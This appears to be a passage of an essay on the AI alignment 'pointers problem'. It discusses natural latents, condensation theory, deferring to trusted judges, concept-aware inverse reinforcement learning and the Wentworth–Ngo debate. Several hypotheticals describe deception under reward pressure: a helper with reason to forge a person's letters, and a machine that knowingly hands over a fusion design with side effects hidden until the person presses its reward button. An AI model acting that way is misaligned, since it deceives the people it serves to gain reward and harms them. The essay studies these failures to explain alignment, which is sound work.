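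Whether Mara's brother is alive passes the test easily, since a doctor could tell from either of his hands. Whether he is well is harder to tell. With the probabilities given earlier, Mara starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it, and one letter leaves 0.51. Ten letters leave about 0.04, provided that his health doesn't change while he writes them and that he writes them himself. If she thinks a flawless forger might be writing the same letters whatever has happened to her brother, no number of letters is enough.

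The parts don't have to be things Mara observes, so she could appeal to the state of her brother's heart and lungs instead of his letters. But she and the machine would then have to make the same predictions about hearts and lungs, and one reason to use the machine is that it has more medical knowledge than she does.

Other things people value leave too few traces for the definition to pick them out. Nozick's readers didn't want a daughter whose husband successfully deceives her, but a well-kept secret may be recorded only in one person's memory. The definition also fails to pick out depression, but because poor sleep or tiredness alone is weak evidence of it.

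In the case of the swapped infants, more than one variable qualifies. DNA from any two of a man's cells shows whether he is the parents' biological son. Any two of the family's old neighbours can say whether he is the boy Mara grew up with. Both variables are highly redundant, and a good model of the world would determine both, but the theorem doesn't settle which of them "my brother" refers to. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

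The guarantee is also an average over what Alice and Bob expect to happen. In 2.6 per cent of mornings, the coin lands heads exactly five times and leaves Alice's variable completely undetermined. Such mornings are too rare to add much to the average, but a machine that acts on a translation might make rare cases common. Similarly, warm hands were excellent evidence of life before ventilators could keep a body warm after the brain had died. The theorem does not cover a machine that has a reason to produce such cases.

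*Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt criticising researchers who name a latent variable and then treat it as something real beyond the observed variables. He would probably have approved of natural latents, because an exactly natural latent is a function of either observed part and so can't mislead anyone in this way. But Mara's preference for a living brother over an undetectable forgery depends on the sort of further fact that Everitt objected to.

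### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a person's picture of the world contains many concepts, some more general than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) covers whole systems of concepts. In a review, *Condensation*, Demski explains it with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks all her questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook labelled with any of them. The clerks aim to fetch as little text as possible.

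Suppose the desk answers two questions about Mara's brother: "How is he, and has his visa come?" and "How is he, and has he found work?" His health, visa and work are three independent facts that each take one bit to record. The table shows how many bits a clerk has to fetch.

| Arrangement | Visa question | Work question | Both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
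| One notebook for each question | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Separate notebooks for health, visa and work | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The last arrangement is best because it stores shared information once and keeps unrelated information apart. Nothing can improve on it, since a clerk always has to fetch at least as much information as the answers contain. Eisenstat calls an arrangement perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions. (The full theory lets a clerk use general notebooks to decode more specific ones, so a notebook on fluid mechanics need not explain calculus again.)

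Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect arrangements of the same material must roughly correspond. *Elementary Condensation* describes this as there being a right answer to what concepts a set of data contains. Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang state in *A Summary of Condensation* that if both arrangements are perfect, each concept in one, together with the more general concepts above it, determines its counterpart in the other. They show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case.

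Gillen and Chiang illustrate the theory with 36 points on a plane, which fall into four clusters that form two groups. Predicting each point from all the points before it is an efficient way to reproduce the whole sequence, but answering a question about the last point then requires the notes on all 36. A model with variables for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the shape that all the clusters share needs far fewer notes to answer small questions. Its score is still not perfect, because a single point gives only a rough location for the centre of its cluster.

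Most of what Mara values is less tidy than this. In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat describes a stricter version of the theory that should give a one-to-one match between two people's concepts if the concepts are far enough apart. His main example has many dice of unknown bias, and each observation is the sum of two rolls. He wants less artificial examples, but he suspects that ordinary visual scenes won't fit. A tree's position affects how a large part of a scene looks, and a branch's shape affects a smaller part of the same region. If the two scales are too close, one can't recover the tree's position without also knowing about the branch.

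Without enough separation, Eisenstat expects a weaker result, in which each of one person's concepts is determined by a small set of the other's. This would be enough for a utility function. If three of the machine's variables together determine whether Mara's brother is well, the machine can still calculate her utility.

Demski lists other limitations. Some data have no condensation that is close to perfect. The theory accounts for the effort of fetching information but not of thinking about it, and Demski finds the rules for labelling and fetching notebooks artificial. The theorem also requires both parties to start with the same questions, so it doesn't compare Mara's answers about her brother with the machine's answers about proteins. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, study a related problem and prove that a learner can identify hidden concepts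 from data if the data contain sufficiently diverse classes. If this condition holds only partly, their method still identifies some of the concepts.

### Trusting a better judge

Translation is hardest when the helper knows much more than the person, which is also when its help is most useful. Demski therefore looks at the problem from the person's side. He asks you to imagine that you want less depression in the world, as you now understand it, and that you meet a practising psychiatrist. She has a philosophy degree, a doctorate in research psychology, and reasonable views on language, science and the mind. She recently won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has already led to better drugs and therapies. You would probably trust her judgement about how depressed somebody is more than your own.

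A person can have a concept without thinking she is the best judge of when it applies, so she can defer to someone whose theory she can't follow. Demski proposes that a machine should pursue a person's values using models that she believes track what she cares about. In statistical terms, she must believe that the machine's estimate of a variable is reliably correlated with the variable's true value.

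Correlation with the person's own estimate would be a bad target. Suppose Mara guesses that her brother is well if his latest letter is cheerful and ill if it isn't. By her own probabilities, she is right 86 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7). One helper reads her letters and guesses as she would. Another is a nurse who visits her brother, and Mara believes the nurse's reports are right 97 per cent of the time, whether or not the latest letter is cheerful.

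| Helper | Agrees with Mara's guess | Is right, according to Mara's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Reads her letters | 100% | 86% |
| Visits her brother | 84% | 97% |

A designer who rewarded agreement would choose the helper who reads the letters, and that helper would have the usual reason to forge them. By Demski's standard, Mara should choose the nurse, even though the nurse will contradict her about one time in six.

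A translator matches corresponding variables in two models, whether or not Mara trusts the machine. Demski's standard starts from her trust, which she can base on how the machine works, whether she thinks it is trying to fool her, and how its judgements turn out, as she might with a doctor. Wentworth still expects a general method of translation to work for most concepts. When the method finds no counterpart, as with ghosts, he wants it to report an error rather than return a wrong answer. He agrees with Demski that the person's own standards should determine what to do about those errors.

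The example of the psychiatrist makes Demski's standard look easier than it is, because she uses the word "depression" and can say how much of it someone has. A machine with no variable for depression gives Mara no estimate to trust until somebody specifies how to compute one from its variables, which is again a translation. Demski's standard then gives her a way to decide whether to accept the result. He also considers dropping the estimate and asking only whether Mara expects the machine's actions to turn out well, but then she would have to trust everything it does.

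People also trust the wrong experts. If Mara's grandmother Ines believes that a medium can tell whether her ancestors' ghosts are content, the medium meets the standard. Demski grants that what counts as tracking a hidden variable more accurately is partly up to us, since there may be no objective fact about the variable. He proposes to settle this, like the choice of a prior, by what the person would endorse on reflection, but that might not rule out the medium.

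### Working out concepts from behaviour

A helper may also have to discover what a person's concepts are. Armstrong proposed in 2019 to begin with partial preferences, the comparisons a person makes within her own mental models. Mara might imagine her brother ill and then well, and prefer him well, without picturing anything else about the world. Such comparisons use her own concepts, but an observer usually sees only her behavior.

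*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how an observer can misread someone's values by misreading their concepts. In its example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, but she assumes that all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who thinks Alice knows about the unlocked building concludes that she prefers fast food.

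Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring someone's goals from her behaviour, makes the same mistake. It looks for the reward function R that best explains a series of actions ζ, assuming that the person plans with an accurate model T of what her actions do. Rane and colleagues infer her simplified model T̃ as well:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

Suppose a machine notices that Mara hasn't applied for a visa to visit her brother. It starts out 90 per cent confident that she wants to go, and thinks it equally likely that she does or doesn't know that people like her can get a visa. If she wants to go and knows this, there is a 10 per cent chance that she still wouldn't have applied. In every other case she certainly wouldn't have. The probability that she wants to go is then

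- if the machine assumes that she knows: (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.47
- if it allows for her not knowing: (0.9 × 0.55) / (0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83

where 0.55 is the average of 0.1 and 1.

Rane and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people walking through mazes to a pink or a yellow square. Blue blocks stood in the way, some with lighter notches that a person could walk through. In the hardest scenario, the walker preferred pink but hadn't noticed that the notches were passable, so she saw a way to reach pink in only one of three mazes and went to yellow in the other two. The standard method identified yellow as her preference with high confidence, while the joint method correctly identified pink.

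The researchers then showed the same walks to 100 people and asked what each walker knew and preferred. In the hardest scenario, 70 per cent identified the preferred square, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. Across the scenarios, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's. Each correlation comes from only four scenarios, so the difference depends heavily on the hardest one. The better evidence is that most people got that scenario right, which is hard to explain unless they allowed for what the walker hadn't noticed.

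Rane and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on how much reward the standard method can lose. With a discount factor γ, the limit is

γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · d,

where R_max is the size of the largest reward and d measures how far the person's model of her actions differs from the true one. If γ is 0.9, this is 90 · R_max · d. No two plans can differ by more than 20 · R_max in that case, so the limit is informative only when d is below about 0.22. It shows that even a small misunderstanding could be costly, but not how often it would be.

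A later paper, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), argues that people and machines need to share concepts before anyone can align their values. The maze experiment supports a narrower claim, because the observer already had every concept that the walker had, plus the passable notch. The researchers also specified in the joint method, in advance, that notches were what a walker might overlook, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless such features. Mara's ignorance about visas is similar, because the machine can describe her picture of the world by leaving something out of its own. Leaving something out doesn't work for "my brother" if the infants were swapped.

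### Does understanding English solve the problem?

People usually tell others what they want in words. In the discussion of *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that words might also be enough to tell a machine. He expected an artificial general intelligence to understand very well what he meant by English words, and what a wiser version of him would want those words to refer to. On this view, designers can find the machine's counterpart to Mara's variable by saying "her brother is well".

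Wentworth replied that a machine can know what someone means without acting on it. Suppose developers train a machine to get a person to press a button as often as possible, and the person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The machine may fully understand that she wants a safe design. But it will still hand over one with side effects if she won't notice them until after she has pressed the button.

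Ngo thought this example changed the subject. He proposed separating the pointers problem, which is to find the right variables, from a motivation problem, which is to make the machine care about them. He imagined talking with an alien about happiness until both sides fully understood the human concept. The alien might still not care whether humans were happy, but it would be odd to call that a failure to find what "happiness" refers to.

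Wentworth answered that even if the machine contains the right variable, its designers have to know which one it is, or have some other way to single it out, before they can build a training signal that depends on it. Suppose they train a machine on a thousand honest reports about Mara's brother. One of its variables represents whether he is well, and another represents whether he says so in his letters. The two match in all thousand cases, so rewards based on those cases can't favour the right one.

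Ngo objected that what counts as singling out a concept depends on how the machine acquires its motives. He described four aliens. One obeys any command it understands, one learns from rewards, one would acquire human values only through brain surgery, and one would acquire them only after thousands of years of selective breeding. An English phrase is enough to single out a concept for the obedient alien, while the surgeon has to find a particular cluster of neurons. Wentworth said that each case still contains a version of the same problem. The command has to cover everything the alien wouldn't guess for itself, the rewards must leave no loopholes, and the surgeon must find the right neurons.

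Ngo is right that understanding a concept differs from caring about it, and that achieving the first makes the pointers problem much less mysterious. But this doesn't remove Wentworth's difficulty, because someone who trains a machine by reward still has to reward the right thing. How much of the difficulty remains depends on which alien the machine resembles. A reader who joined the discussion after GPT-4's release thought that systems like it were already close to the obedient alien. If you ask such a system to pass the butter, it understands that you mean the butter on the table, although nobody can point to its concept of butter.

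That is good evidence about everyday requests, where the speaker can see whether she got what she asked for. Another participant doubted that it would extend to specialised subjects. A machine's concept of a fusion generator might capture the most efficient way to produce fusion and leave out the safety features a person takes for granted.

### Human concepts inside trained networks

Researchers can also look directly for human concepts inside a network. Wentworth and Lorell give several reasons to think that networks often contain them. Researchers have found many interpretable features in neural networks, some of which seem to represent human concepts. Engineers have merged separately trained networks, which would be surprising if each had organised its knowledge differently. And a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggests that modern networks largely converge on similar internal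 representations.

Convergence among networks is weaker evidence about people than it appears, however, because networks that learn from similar material might come to resemble one another without resembling us. Comparing networks' categories with human ones is more direct. *Asking without Telling* (2020) trained classifiers to answer a yes-or-no question from the internal states of BERT and ELMo, two early language models. Each classifier first had to sort every item into one of several unlabelled groups. Some of the groups matched familiar categories, such as whether a name belonged to a person. Others reflected distinctions that the standard categories lack, such as one between large and small numbers.

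Current models are far more capable than BERT, so this study is a poor guide to how much they understand. But its mixed result illustrates why finding a familiar concept isn't enough. Two concepts can match on nearly all ordinary text and still differ in the unusual cases where Mara most needs them to match. For example, a variable that separates the names of people from the names of cities may be useless for deciding whether a simulated brother is a person.

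Language can provide evidence that Mara's own life can't. If a flawless forger writes the letters she gets from her brother, she will never receive a correct label for that case. A novelist can supply one by telling the reader that the brother died in the spring and that a neighbour has been writing in his name since then. A model trained on such stories can learn to distinguish between the brother being well and his letters saying he is, and researchers can check whether it has different internal variables for the two. They would then have to find out which variable guides the model when it reads a real letter, without a narrator to tell it what happened.
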